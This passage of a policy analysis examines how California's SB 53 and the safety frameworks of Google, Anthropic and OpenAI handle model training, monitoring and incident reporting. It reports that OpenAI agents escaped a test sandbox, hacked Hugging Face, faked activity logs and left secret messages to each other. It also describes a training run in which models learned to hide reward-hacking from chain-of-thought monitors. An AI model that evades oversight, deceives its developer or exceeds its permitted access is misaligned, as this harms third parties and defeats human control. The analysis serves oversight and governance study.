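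Before SB 53 passed, Anthropic's *The need for transparency in frontier AI* proposed making it illegal for a laboratory to lie about complying with "its framework". A company with two documents could argue that this wording covers only lies about the one designated as its framework. SB 53's ban is broader and leaves less room for this argument.

The voluntary policy covers the risk that a model could corrupt the training of its successors and so raise the odds of a later global catastrophe. A false statement about that risk would fall under this part of the ban only if the risk also met the single-incident test in the Act's definition of catastrophic risk.

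### The case against prescribing methods

The December announcement also described a federal law that Anthropic had proposed earlier in 2025. Anthropic said the proposal would make safety practices visible but would not "lock in specific technical approaches" that could become outdated. It had supported SB 53 for a similar reason, preferring disclosure to technical mandates.

Anthropic's experience with its own rules offers some support for the argument. In October 2024, it dropped a requirement to test models every three months because the schedule had led teams to favor frequent tests over thorough ones. It also dropped a rule about spending 1% of computing power on drawing out a model's abilities, explaining that specific methods can become outdated. It now considers lists of required controls for future models "overly rigid".

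These examples concern tests and safeguards, but the problem could be worse for training. If a law had required people to score every answer used in safety training, developers would have had to keep spending money on that method instead of on scalable oversight, even as it became less effective because models took on work that people could not reliably judge.

Anthropic also benefits from loose rules, and its revisions have mostly weakened its promises. Zhu traced the commitments in the policy's first version to the second and found that 47 of the 57 that materially changed had become weaker, disappeared or moved elsewhere. In the February 2026 rewrite, the figure was 56 of 60. The counts depend partly on judgment, since language models did much of the classification and no one but Zhu checked it independently. Some of the weaker rules may have been sensible corrections.

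The best argument for regulating training directly is that testing has limits. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) point out in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that a model hiding a dangerous goal during tests can produce the same results as a model without one. When inspectors cannot reliably find faults in a finished product, regulators often control how it is made, as they do with sterile drugs. On this reasoning, a state concerned about models evading human control should look at their training.

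But regulators know which processes sterilize a drug, whereas nobody has shown that a particular training process reliably prevents hidden goals. Prescribing one now could give false confidence. The argument better supports requiring companies to describe the process they use and provide evidence of its effects. Seth and Sankarapu suggest comparing a model before and after training, along with testing its internal activity. This comparison could work with many training methods, so requiring it would not commit companies to any one of them. They propose adding this evidence to voluntary testing agreements first, and acknowledge that tools for studying a model's internal workings are not yet sufficient on their own.

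A legislature could also reduce the danger of lock-in by letting an agency revise the rules. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it said that regulators should be able to update rules as the technology advances. The enacted law doesn't give any agency the power to update the rules on what frameworks must contain.

By June 2026, Anthropic had written in its *Advanced AI Framework* that transparency alone was "not sufficient" (Anthropic, 2026). It proposed that the law require a risk report from developers at least every six months and an independent evaluator who could read the unredacted report, test the developer's most capable models and question the developer about its safeguards. It also set out ways for a government agency to block or deter the release of models that still posed a significant catastrophic risk.

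The proposal does not prescribe a training method, but it would legally require the Risk Reports that Anthropic now publishes voluntarily, and an evaluator could ask how safety training had changed a model. The agency's proposed powers to intervene apply to deployment, so a poor answer could keep a model off the market but would not stop the company from training it.

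## Google: safety fine-tuning counted as a deployment mitigation

Google has kept its commitments on catastrophic risk in one document, unlike Anthropic and OpenAI. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 on April 17, 2026. That was still the newest version on September 23, according to Rijo's *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (2026). Google says in the framework that it applies mitigations during training, but it classes safety fine-tuning, such as refusal training, as a "deployment mitigation". This classification affects when Google has to judge whether the fine-tuning is good enough.

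Google's framework is the obvious candidate for the document SB 53 requires, because Google does not appear to have published a separate compliance document. However, Google does not identify it as that document. The framework's only reference to the Act is a footnote link to Anthropic's compliance framework. Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, lists all versions of the framework on its website without mentioning the Act.

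If version 3.1 is the SB 53 framework, it probably counted as a material modification of version 3.0, which Google had published a week before Newsom signed the Act. Google gave its reason for the change in an update to an older post, Flynn, King and Dragan's *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (2025). It said that new, lower thresholds would help it spot less extreme risks sooner.

### The thresholds

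A Critical Capability Level (CCL) is the smallest set of abilities a model would need to cause severe harm along a foreseeable path if nobody mitigated the risk. Version 3.1 adds lower levels, called Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs), for harm that is "significant" but not severe.

| Risk | Type | A model reaches the level if it |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | CCL | helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
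| The same weapons | TCL | helps the same people enough to create a material risk of significant harm |
| Cyberattacks | CCL | helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| Harmful manipulation (exploratory) | CCL | can systematically change beliefs and behavior in high-stakes settings, adding expected harm on a severe scale |
| AI research: acceleration | CCL | has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate |
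| AI research: automation | CCL | can do all the work of any Google team improving AI capabilities, at about the same cost |
| Stealth and situational awareness | TCL | understands its surroundings and evades basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out its significantly undermining human control |

Google puts no numbers on "severe" or "significant". An attack that killed 60 people would meet the Act's definition of a catastrophe, but a reader cannot tell whether Google would call it severe. The TCL partly covers this gap for weapons. Google has no TCL for cyberattacks or manipulation, so a model could conceivably pose a catastrophic risk under the Act in those areas without reaching any of Google's levels.

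### The five steps

Google manages these risks in five steps:

1. It identifies risks that could be significant or severe.
2. It assesses inherent risk, meaning what the model could contribute to without mitigations.
3. It applies mitigations.
4. It assesses the residual risk.
5. It decides whether that risk is acceptable.

Google says it does this "as appropriate" throughout development, on various checkpoints (saved copies of a model). It is more definite about the timing of two checks: a full capability assessment before it first releases a new frontier model outside the company, and a lighter check when it finishes a round of post-training, to see whether the new version has gained enough ability to need another full assessment. Google doesn't specify when it runs any assessment during pre-training.

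Each CCL also has an alert threshold slightly below it. A model that crosses the alert threshold may reach the CCL before Google's next full assessment.

### Two categories of mitigation

Google writes that it applies safety and security mitigations throughout a model's lifecycle, "including as part of our training and model development phase". OpenAI's May framework contains no such statement. Google would contradict its framework if it trained a frontier model without any mitigation, but the sentence doesn't specify a method or a minimum amount of mitigation.

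The framework then sorts all mitigations into two categories. Security mitigations protect the weights from theft and tampering. Deployment mitigations counter misuse or misaligned behavior "in deployments". The glossary's examples of these include safety post-training, monitoring, account moderation, identity checks and payments to people who report flaws. Google sorts by purpose, so refusal training and a filter fall in the same category even though only the training changes the model. The framework does not mention removing dangerous material from pre-training data.

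Two other Google documents treat training separately from other safeguards. In an update on its responsible AI work, Google (2026) described using supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to align models with its safety policies, and separately listed filters and system instructions as "out-of-model mitigations". Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published with its newest model in October, covers model training in its own section, before the safeguards that operate while the model runs. The framework's grouping does not seem to be a response to SB 53. AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*, an entry in a database of AI policies, records that Version 2.0, from February 2025, already classed safety fine-tuning as a deployment mitigation.

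Google's conditions for accepting risk require deployment mitigations for misuse, including safety fine-tuning, to be adequate only before external release. Google may therefore keep training a model that has reached the cyber CCL, and let its staff use it, even if the model's refusal training barely works. For the AI research CCLs and the stealth TCL, deployment mitigations must also be adequate before "high-risk" internal deployment, such as having the model build Google's security systems or automate AI research. Both rules expressly exclude "further development".

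This timing is reasonable for misuse. Outsiders cannot misuse a model they cannot reach, and a developer whose model refuses too little needs to train it further, which a rule requiring adequate refusals before more training would prevent. Requiring alignment before more training would create the same problem, since training is also how a developer would correct a model's goals. But a misaligned model that can run programs could do harm during training. A condition on development could address that danger by requiring adequate containment during the run, without requiring the model to be aligned already. Google's framework has no such condition.

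Google exempts further development only from the deployment mitigations. Once a model has reached any of the levels, it still needs adequate security before Google will deem its further development acceptable. This resembles Anthropic's promise, dropped in February, to pause training until it had protected the weights. Google's version is looser because Google does not promise to stop a training run. It can also judge its security adequate on the grounds that other companies apply the same security to similar models.

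For the three misuse CCLs, Google recommends Security Level 2+, a standard that may include reviewing training data for signs of tampering. That review would not assess whether Google's own choice of data was safe.

Clause (4) of the Act applies to extensive internal use whatever the type of risk, whereas Google is more selective. Google says background checks and limits on access are enough for now to address misuse by its own staff. That counts as an approach, so it probably satisfies the clause. Under this approach, nobody has to review a model's refusal training before thousands of employees start using the model.

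### One model, from alert to decision

Gemini 3.1 Pro crossed the alert threshold for cyberattacks but did not reach the CCL, according to *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a summary by ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' policies. Suppose Google trained that model further under version 3.1 of the framework, and the resulting model reached the CCL.

1. **Alert.** Google must assess how close the model is to the CCL, which informs a response plan. It could ask which training data or rewards had improved the model's hacking, but the framework does not require this. If Google finds the model still "distant" from the CCL and the risk acceptable, the plan may simply move the alert threshold.
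2. **More training.** When the post-training run ends, Google checks whether the model's abilities have materially increased. The check draws on facts such as the model's origin, size and benchmark scores. It does not have to cover whether the run weakened the model's refusals.
3. **Full assessment.** Before releasing the new version, Google tests what it can do and finds that it has reached the CCL. These tests measure hacking ability, not the effects of safety training.
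4. **Choice of safeguards.** Google must develop safeguards against the misuse, which "may include" safety post-training. This is where Google would choose between training the model to refuse and relying on filters. The framework does not require it to use both or to explain its choice.
5. **Residual risk.** Google must test how robust the safeguards are. If it relied on refusal training, the tests would examine the results of that training, though not the examples or rewards behind it. Because the model has reached a CCL, Google must also write a safety case, an argument others can assess that it has reduced the risk to an acceptable level. The safety case could include evidence about training, but it does not have to, and Google does not promise to publish it.
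6. **Decision.** "The appropriate governance function" must find the residual risk acceptable before external release. It could send the model back for more training, add a filter or limit who gets access.

Because Google judges the safeguards together, weak training can go unnoticed when the filter is strong. Suppose a filter stops 99% of dangerous requests and refusal training independently stops 60%. Of 1,000 such requests, 4 would get through both safeguards, compared with 10 through the filter alone. Google could reasonably find either figure acceptable, but the training would matter far more if someone stole the weights, because they could run the model without the filter.

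Google may also consider the safeguards on competitors' models. If a rival has already released an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, Google can conclude that its own release adds little risk. Google could therefore judge the same refusal training inadequate at first and adequate later, without any change to the model.

Limiting access can also substitute for training. On September 30, 2026, Google released Gemini 4 Argon only to a limited group, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The group was made up of vetted cyber defenders, who got access without the usual guardrails, as Kovacs reported in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (2026). Google opened the model to everyone on October 13, as Kavukcuoglu announced in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). The framework counts the size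 of a deployment as a factor in residual risk, which supports this kind of staged release. It also allows Google to skip the full capability assessment for a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers.

### Alignment training and the stealth threshold

For AI research and misalignment risks, section 3.1.2 of the framework lists limiting what a model can do, monitoring it and escalating problems, auditing, and "alignment training". Only alignment training changes the model. As with misuse, Google writes that its safeguards "may include" these measures, so it could rely entirely on restrictions and monitoring.

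Once a model reaches the stealth TCL, Google commits to periodically assessing the misalignment risk, and it may consider the model's alignment propensities (what it tends to do). Google can accept the risk if its mitigations are adequate or if it judges the model very unlikely to have propensities that could lead to significant harm. Successful alignment training could therefore satisfy the second condition without any other deployment mitigation. That gives Google a reason to invest in such training, but it also makes the decision depend heavily on tests of propensity, which a model with a hidden goal might pass.

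Google's example of an extra safeguard for such a model is monitoring its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Choices made in training can weaken that safeguard. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the Argon safety report on an experiment in which Google analyzed a small training run, not part of any production model, that put direct pressure on the model's written thoughts. When the model cheated to earn a reward, it did not mention what it was doing in 11.2% of cases at the start of the run and 36.4% by the end. Signs of cheating in its solutions rose by 26% in relative terms, while words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent. In a comparable run without visible thoughts, the model mentioned cheating about as often at the end as at the start.

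A monitor that detected cheating only when the model's output mentioned it would thus have missed more than three times as large a share by the end of training. This was one small run, and the effect in a production model could differ. But it shows that a review just before deployment may come late, because training may already have made the monitor less reliable. Google deserves credit for measuring and publishing the effect, which its framework does not require it to look for.

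### Who makes the judgment

The GovAI researcher's post, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the new version a meaningful improvement. Earlier versions mainly tied mitigations to severe harm, while the TCLs make Google act sooner. The researcher also praises the stronger protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals, and finds the five-step process easier to follow.

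The post is more critical of the stealth TCL, which the researcher considers arguably the most important one to get right. The TCL's definition is "notably vague", and it is unclear which tests would show that a model had reached it. This affects training because reaching the TCL triggers the periodic assessments of misalignment. A model reaches the TCL if Google "cannot rule out" a serious loss of control. This wording is a strength because uncertainty should count in favor of caution, but Google decides what it can rule out.

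The researcher also objects more broadly that the framework relies on internal judgment. It provides for outside experts "as needed", without specifying when Google would consult them or what they would see. It also does not identify who can block a release or what happens when teams disagree. Google acknowledges that its assessments will often be partly subjective. Google does use outsiders in practice, and the Argon report has sections on independent testing for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, but Google could stop most of this testing without breaking a promise in the framework.

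Google has since moved some of the people who make these judgments. *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (Darth Sahara, 2026), published on the Russian technology site iXBT, reported that 90 specialists who assess Gemini's risks would leave DeepMind in September for the unit responsible for public policy and government relations. The move could make them more independent of the researchers who build the models, or it could bring them closer to colleagues who defend the company's interests. The framework names no team or official, so Google could make this change without amending it, and so without publishing a justification under the Act.

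## The July 2026 break-in and the proposal to monitor models in training

The firmest checks in OpenAI's, xAI's and Google's frameworks come just before a model's release. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into another company's systems at an earlier stage, while OpenAI was still testing the models' capabilities.

According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack and had switched off their safety filters to get an accurate result. The models, which included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, were running in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no direct route to the open internet. They got out and broke into Hugging Face, looking for information that would help them on the test. OpenAI had told them to hack, but not to leave the sandbox or attack another company.

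The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, according to the California Attorney General's Office. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack before OpenAI connected it to its own testing.

### Four kinds of critical safety incident

SB 53 requires a developer to report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The California Legislature defined four kinds of incident.

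| Kind of incident | What the break-in involved | What was missing or in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or changing or stealing them, resulting in death or bodily injury | No reported access to weights | Both elements |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about | A cyberattack without human oversight, by models that had evaded their developer's control | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
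| Loss of control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury | Loss of control | Death or injury |
| A model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Deception, including false activity logs | Whether the evaluation was of the excluded type, and whether the risk had increased enough |

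Without the requirement of physical injury in the third row, losing control of a frontier model would be enough to require a report, and OpenAI would have had to report the break-in. Lawmakers added some of these limits late in the bill's passage. The California State Assembly's September 2025 analysis lists an amendment that narrowed certain categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm". The San Francisco Public Press reported that lawmakers had weakened a provision on reporting hacking.

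The fourth kind requires no injury, so it offers the best argument that OpenAI was required to file a report. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that METR's outside investigation found agents had left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their activity logs. Developers use such logs to see what their agents are doing, so faking them looks like deception aimed at monitoring.

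KQED described the Act as expressly excluding the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) likewise described the reporting duty as limited to behavior outside an evaluation. The Act's exclusion is narrower than either description, covering only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". The behavior is deceiving the developer to get around its controls, whereas OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking.

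OpenAI could answer that a hacking test with the filters off also invites deception, because hackers routinely cover their tracks. That answer would be good if the agents had deceived only a simulated target, but it is weaker for false records that misled OpenAI itself.

The other condition, "materially increased catastrophic risk", is harder to apply because the Act sets no baseline for the increase. Agents that can leave a sandbox, hide their activity and attack a real company seem more likely to cause a disaster than agents that cannot. But faking a log to do well on a test may be only weak evidence that a model could cause a catastrophe as the Act defines it. A court could reasonably decide either way.

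State officials decided that OpenAI did not have to report. At an Assembly hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said the hack "did not meet the threshold". METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, published their findings in late August, so officials may not have considered the faked logs. A spokesperson for the office told Mission Local that the Act was not meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident. That is true, but it does not explain why this incident fell outside the fourth kind.

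Mission Local reported in September that the Act had not covered several other incidents either. Anthropic and Meta had disclosed that their systems gained unauthorized access to outside organizations, and Reuters had linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May.

A report to the state would have added little to what the public knew about the attack on Hugging Face. Such reports are exempt from California's public records law, and OpenAI announced its role within days of Hugging Face disclosing it. The reporting gap matters more for incidents that nobody announces. OpenAI later admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

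### Lawmakers' reactions

Senator Wiener told KQED in July that SB 53 was still a strong law, but that the work was unfinished. By September, he was arguing that SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, would have covered the incident. Nathan Calvin of Encode told Mission Local that the earlier bill could have led to mandatory audits and an obligation to prevent such losses of control. Neither requirement would have guaranteed a secure sandbox, but an auditor might have examined the sandbox before July.

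Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". During the earlier dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, an OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company was "confident" in its compliance.

Newsom's office responded to critics by saying that the legislature had designed SB 53 to allow for updates as threats changed. But the Department of Technology's yearly review covers only three definitions, and "critical safety incident" is not one of them. Changing that definition would require a new bill, and nobody has a statutory duty to propose one.

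### Whether the framework duties covered the test

Before the break-in, the Act also required OpenAI to follow its own framework. Clause (10) covers catastrophic risk from a company's internal use of its models, but it is unclear whether testing an unreleased model counts as "use".

OpenAI was using the models in the ordinary sense of the word, since they were running programs on its computers. They also circumvented the company's oversight, a danger listed in clause (10). The case for calling this "use" is stronger than it would be for a training run, because a test is meant to have the model perform tasks, not to change its weights.

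The Act's definition of deployment supports the opposite reading, because it groups "developing or evaluating" a model together. The Act elsewhere lists development separately from use, so a court could treat the July test as development, in which case clause (10) would not apply to it.

Even if the test counted as internal use, clause (10) required only that OpenAI describe how it managed the risk. In its May framework, OpenAI allowed "continued development and internal use" of a model if the remaining risk was acceptable. An investigator could ask whether anyone had approved the unreleased model on that basis, and whether the approval covered running it without filters. A missing approval would prove a breach only if the framework required approval for a test, which it does not clearly do.

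Clause (3) also bases mitigations on the results of capability tests, so the tests come before the mitigations. Testers have good reason to remove filters, since a filter can hide an ability that a thief or a determined user could bring out. As a result, a developer may have the fewest safeguards on a model when it is trying hardest to make the model do something dangerous.

A framework can address this by setting rules for the test, such as how strong the sandbox must be and who monitors it, but none of the ten clauses specifically requires such rules. An earlier draft came closer on one point. According to the California State Assembly's July 2025 analysis, it would have required developers to disclose information about their ability to shut down a model under their control in a critical incident. The enacted clauses omit this requirement.

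Clause (8) requires a developer to describe how it identifies critical safety incidents, and it cannot identify them without monitoring its models. However, the 15-day reporting period starts only when the developer discovers an incident. According to the state, OpenAI said it learned of the July attack from Hugging Face days after it happened. If a developer monitors its tests poorly, it may discover an incident late or not at all, which would delay the reporting duty or keep it from starting.

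### What OpenAI proposed

On August 21, 2026, OpenAI's global affairs team published a LinkedIn post asking California to strengthen SB 53. OpenAI wanted the law to require "monitoring of frontier models under training or evaluation for potential serious incidents", as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. It defined a serious incident as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI also asked for stronger cybersecurity throughout development, to stop models from circumventing a developer's internal controls.

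The Next Web cites a Politico report that the break-in fell outside the state's disclosure and enforcement rules. OpenAI's amendment would address part of that gap by requiring developers to look for conduct like the break-in. It would also extend the Act's duties to training for the first time.

Under the proposal, developers would monitor their own models, often with other AI systems. According to Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, METR has testified to Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models under test, or on prompts to restrain them. The proposal would not by itself let a regulator or an outside auditor see the process.

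The proposal's definition of a serious incident is also narrow. It would cover the Hugging Face attack. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), part of a private lawsuit against five AI developers, lists an OpenAI agent's unauthorized access to an Australian government health database, which the definition would probably also cover. The complaint also describes an Anthropic model sending a false report to the Philadelphia police, which the definition would probably not cover because sending a report doesn't bypass a security control.

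OpenAI's agents also gained administrator-level access to important OpenAI systems. The definition would not cover that attack because OpenAI is not a third party to its own training, although the separate request for stronger cybersecurity might address it.

Unless the legislature also changed the definition of a critical safety incident, a developer could catch a model breaking into a company, stop it, and have no duty under SB 53 to tell the state.

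### Watching training without choosing the method

The amendment would regulate what developers monitor for during training, but not how they train their models. During pre-training, a model mostly predicts text, so there is little behavior to monitor. During reinforcement learning, it may run programs and attempt long tasks on real computers, and a monitor could catch it trying to access other systems.

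Suppose a developer rewards a model for finding flaws in practice software, and the model starts attacking an outside company's server. The required monitor raises an alarm, and the developer cuts the connection. The developer could then resume training with the same data and rewards. It would have met its duty to monitor, even though those rewards might still be reinforcing attacks on outside servers.

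Monitoring could still change training indirectly. Engineers could use a record of such attempts to see which tasks and rewards tend to produce them, and a company facing public embarrassment or a lawsuit would have a reason to fix the cause. But if a rule required monitoring and still allowed developers to train models not to trigger the monitor, the monitor could stop detecting the behavior. In the small training run that Google described in its Argon report, direct pressure on a model's written reasoning made the model less likely to mention its cheating.

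According to KQED, OpenAI wrote after the July attack that it needed to strengthen its models' alignment, its cyber protections during evaluation, and its monitoring of internal tests. Its proposed amendment covers protections and monitoring but leaves out alignment, which of the three depends most directly on training.

Representative Ro Khanna, who had opposed SB 1047, told Mission Local that a federal AI Safety Institute should "regulate reinforcement learning, the exact issue that caused" the incident. His explanation is plausible, since reinforcement learning rewards success and the agents went to great lengths to do well on a test. Ariel Herbert-Voss, OpenAI's first security hire, had worried while working there about models that "reward-hack their way through the infrastructure" they run on. But no one has proven that different rewards would have prevented the attack, and a better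 sandbox might have stopped the same models. The evidence is therefore stronger for regulating containment than for prescribing rewards.

### Costs, competitors and the lack of an amendment

Monitoring every training run and evaluation would be expensive. According to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), OpenAI said that tightening its own security for training and evaluation had taken "substantial engineering work" and caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". After finding that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, OpenAI also paused some internal work on that model until it had stronger controls.

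Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the proposal could create a regulatory "moat" around established developers. OpenAI already has the staff and systems, while a smaller company would have to pay for new teams, technology and review committees. Kimura acknowledged that the protections might also be necessary.

The size of the moat would depend on which companies the amendment covered. If it applied only to large frontier developers, the revenue test would exempt startups. If it covered every frontier developer, a young company with little revenue would have to monitor any training run above the computing threshold. One argument for the wider rule is that an escaped agent can do as much harm whether or not its developer makes money. A company that can pay for a training run of that size can probably also afford some monitoring.

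OpenAI had made the argument about small companies itself. In an August letter to Newsom, OpenAI (2025) urged California to avoid state rules that duplicated or conflicted with European and federal ones, and warned that large firms could absorb compliance costs while "early-stage teams often cannot". The reversal makes Kimura's suspicion reasonable, but it doesn't show that the proposal is bad. The July attack had also given OpenAI new evidence about what its models could do during testing.

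On September 3, Wiener joined other lawmakers in calling for frontier companies to slow AI development, but did not call for a full pause. OpenAI has since called for shared standards on "when development should slow or stop". Such standards could affect training more than monitoring would, because they could end a training run, but developers would still choose the data and rewards.

Neither Wiener nor any major developer other than OpenAI appears to have taken a public position on the amendment itself. As of early December 2026, no legislator appears to have introduced it, and the legislature has not passed it. OpenAI requested it only ten days before the legislative session ended on August 31.

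### California's lawsuit

The state sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16, 2026, under unfair competition and public nuisance laws that are older and more general than SB 53. SB 53 does not appear in the complaint's caption or opening allegations.

The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unfair, unlawful or fraudulent business practices, as Lecher explained in *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026). The state can argue that OpenAI acted unfairly by testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and fraudulently by giving misleading assurances about them. Neither argument depends on a breach of SB 53. But a practice is "unlawful" if it breaks another law, and the state could cite SB 53 as that law. The state alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies. If those policies included the framework OpenAI had designated under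 SB 53, the same facts could support a claim that OpenAI broke the Act.

That route would require the state to show which promise OpenAI broke, and the May framework contains few specific promises about testing. The nuisance claim avoids this problem. The state argues that governments, businesses and other computer users should not have to bear the cost of protecting themselves from unsafe experiments.

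The state also wants a court order forcing OpenAI to change its practices, a remedy SB 53 does not provide. The Act does provide for penalties, but late amendments cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million, according to the September 2025 Assembly analysis.

OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Barmann 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*). This complaint has some basis, since other companies have had similar incidents, but it does not answer the allegation that OpenAI's sandbox and monitoring were inadequate. The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation by answering subpoenas with blog posts, public information and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively.

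Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other advocacy groups filed the private lawsuit four days earlier against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI companies. They also rely on the Unfair Competition Law and seek court orders. They argue that the companies have no reliable way to control their systems and that the danger will grow as the companies make them more capable. Their argument challenges continued development, not just one company's testing. The groups could not have sued for penalties under SB 53, because only the Attorney General can do so.

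The state's case could affect training more directly than SB 53 does. In its complaint, the state alleges that OpenAI deliberately omits or removes safeguards while "experimenting with and training its models". If the state wins, a court could order OpenAI to use stronger containment or live monitoring during that work. An order to keep every safeguard on would be harder to justify, because OpenAI needs to know what a model can do without safeguards. The opening allegations concern safeguards, containment and oversight, not the data or rewards OpenAI uses.

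## Whether outsiders can check what a framework says about training

### What the Act makes visible

A lawsuit can force a company to hand over records of how it trains its models. Without a lawsuit, outsiders depend mostly on what the company chooses to publish and the little that SB 53 requires it to publish.

Outsiders' main source is the transparency report, which a developer must publish by the time it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. Every frontier developer must include seven basic items, none of which concerns training: its website, a way to contact it, the model's release date, languages, types of output and intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. A large frontier developer must also include the summaries described earlier, which cover its risk assessments and the "other steps taken" to fulfill its framework. A developer can meet these requirements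 by publishing a system card that contains all of this information.

Training is most likely to appear among the "other steps". If a company promises refusal training in its framework, that training is a step taken to fulfill the framework, so the company has to mention it in the report. One sentence would probably be enough, because the Act requires only summaries. The Act encourages, but does not require, companies to match or exceed the industry's best practices in these reports.

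A developer doesn't need a transparency report for a model that stays inside the company. Instead, it sends the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use. An earlier version of the bill would have made information about these assessments public, according to the California State Assembly's September 2025 analysis. The Office's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* web page now links to a portal where companies file the summaries confidentially.

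The summaries are exempt from California's public records law, and only staff with a specific need may see them. The Act requires the Office to review the incident reports that developers send, but not the summaries, so no one would have to read a summary in which a company explained how training had made a model more likely to evade oversight. The Act also lets the Office pass incident reports and whistleblowers' reports to the legislature, the Governor and the federal government, but does not mention the summaries.

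From 2027, the Office will publish a yearly report on safety incidents. As Johnson (2025) reported for the news site CalMatters, the information will be anonymous, so the public won't learn which models were involved.

Companies may also redact what they publish, but only when necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. Training methods are an obvious candidate for redaction as trade secrets, since a competitor could copy them. The Attorney General can subpoena records, as the office did after the Hugging Face break-in, but the Act does not provide for routine inspection of redacted passages.

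A company must explain its redactions, so readers at least learn that something is missing. But if a company leaves its training method out of the framework, it has no redaction to explain, and the framework may not show readers that anything is missing.

Employees are another possible source, because the Act protects staff who report violations to the Attorney General, and a false statement about safety training could be a violation. These protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so someone who writes examples of refusals might not qualify. California's general whistleblower law would still apply to that person.

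### What the Grok 4.20 card reveals

xAI's system card for Grok 4.20, from April 2026, is a useful case because the company's framework at the time promised training for both refusals and honesty. From the training steps that xAI named in the card, a reader can tell that it changed the model itself and did not rely only on filters.

A framework's account of its training is much harder to check. Someone who sends dangerous requests to the public product is testing the filter and the training together, and can't tell from a blocked answer which one worked. Honesty is easier to test because outsiders can run a benchmark such as MASK, but a low rate of lying doesn't show what produced it.

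The most useful addition would be results from the same test run on the model before and after its safety training, with the filters off both times. If the model refused 20% of dangerous requests before and 90% after, readers would have some evidence that the training worked, and would know how much protection would remain if someone stole the weights. SB 53 doesn't require companies to publish this comparison.

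### How much the frameworks promise

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, published in December 2025, assessed how much companies commit to in their frameworks. Researchers at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management, scored 12 frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A single researcher gave each initial score, from 0% to 100%, and two others reviewed all the scores for consistency. Firm commitments scored higher than statements about what a company "may" do.

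The part on risk treatment covers security, safeguards against misuse, and measures against loss of control. The median score was 21%. The four companies discussed in earlier sections scored as follows.

| Company | Risk treatment score |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 41% |
| OpenAI | 38% |
| Google DeepMind | 27% |
| xAI | 5% |

A company that adopted the best practice the researchers found for each criterion would have scored 54%, so most companies could have promised much more using practices that already existed. Companies scored lowest, with a median of 6%, on measures against loss of control, the risk for which training matters most.

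The scores do not separate training from filters because the researchers counted fine-tuning as a deployment measure, together with filters and monitoring. A company that promised only filters could therefore score as well on misuse as one that also promised refusal training. Some scores also depend heavily on how the researchers sorted the promises. They gave no company more than 10% for numerical limits on its safeguards, which seems inconsistent with xAI's August 2025 limit of answering fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions.

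A company could fairly object that the study graded documents rather than safety. A company may have careful engineers despite a terse framework, or may ignore a detailed one. The researchers acknowledge both possibilities, noting that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card after promising to share evaluation results. They also describe their standard as aspirational, because aviation and nuclear power had decades to develop their standards. Several of the frameworks have changed since the study.

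This reply is a good answer to anyone who treats 41% as a measure of how safe Anthropic is. It is much less reassuring to outsiders, who have only the document. The researchers also say that without independent audits, outsiders can't distinguish a careful company that writes little from a careless one.

### Changes that the changelog leaves out

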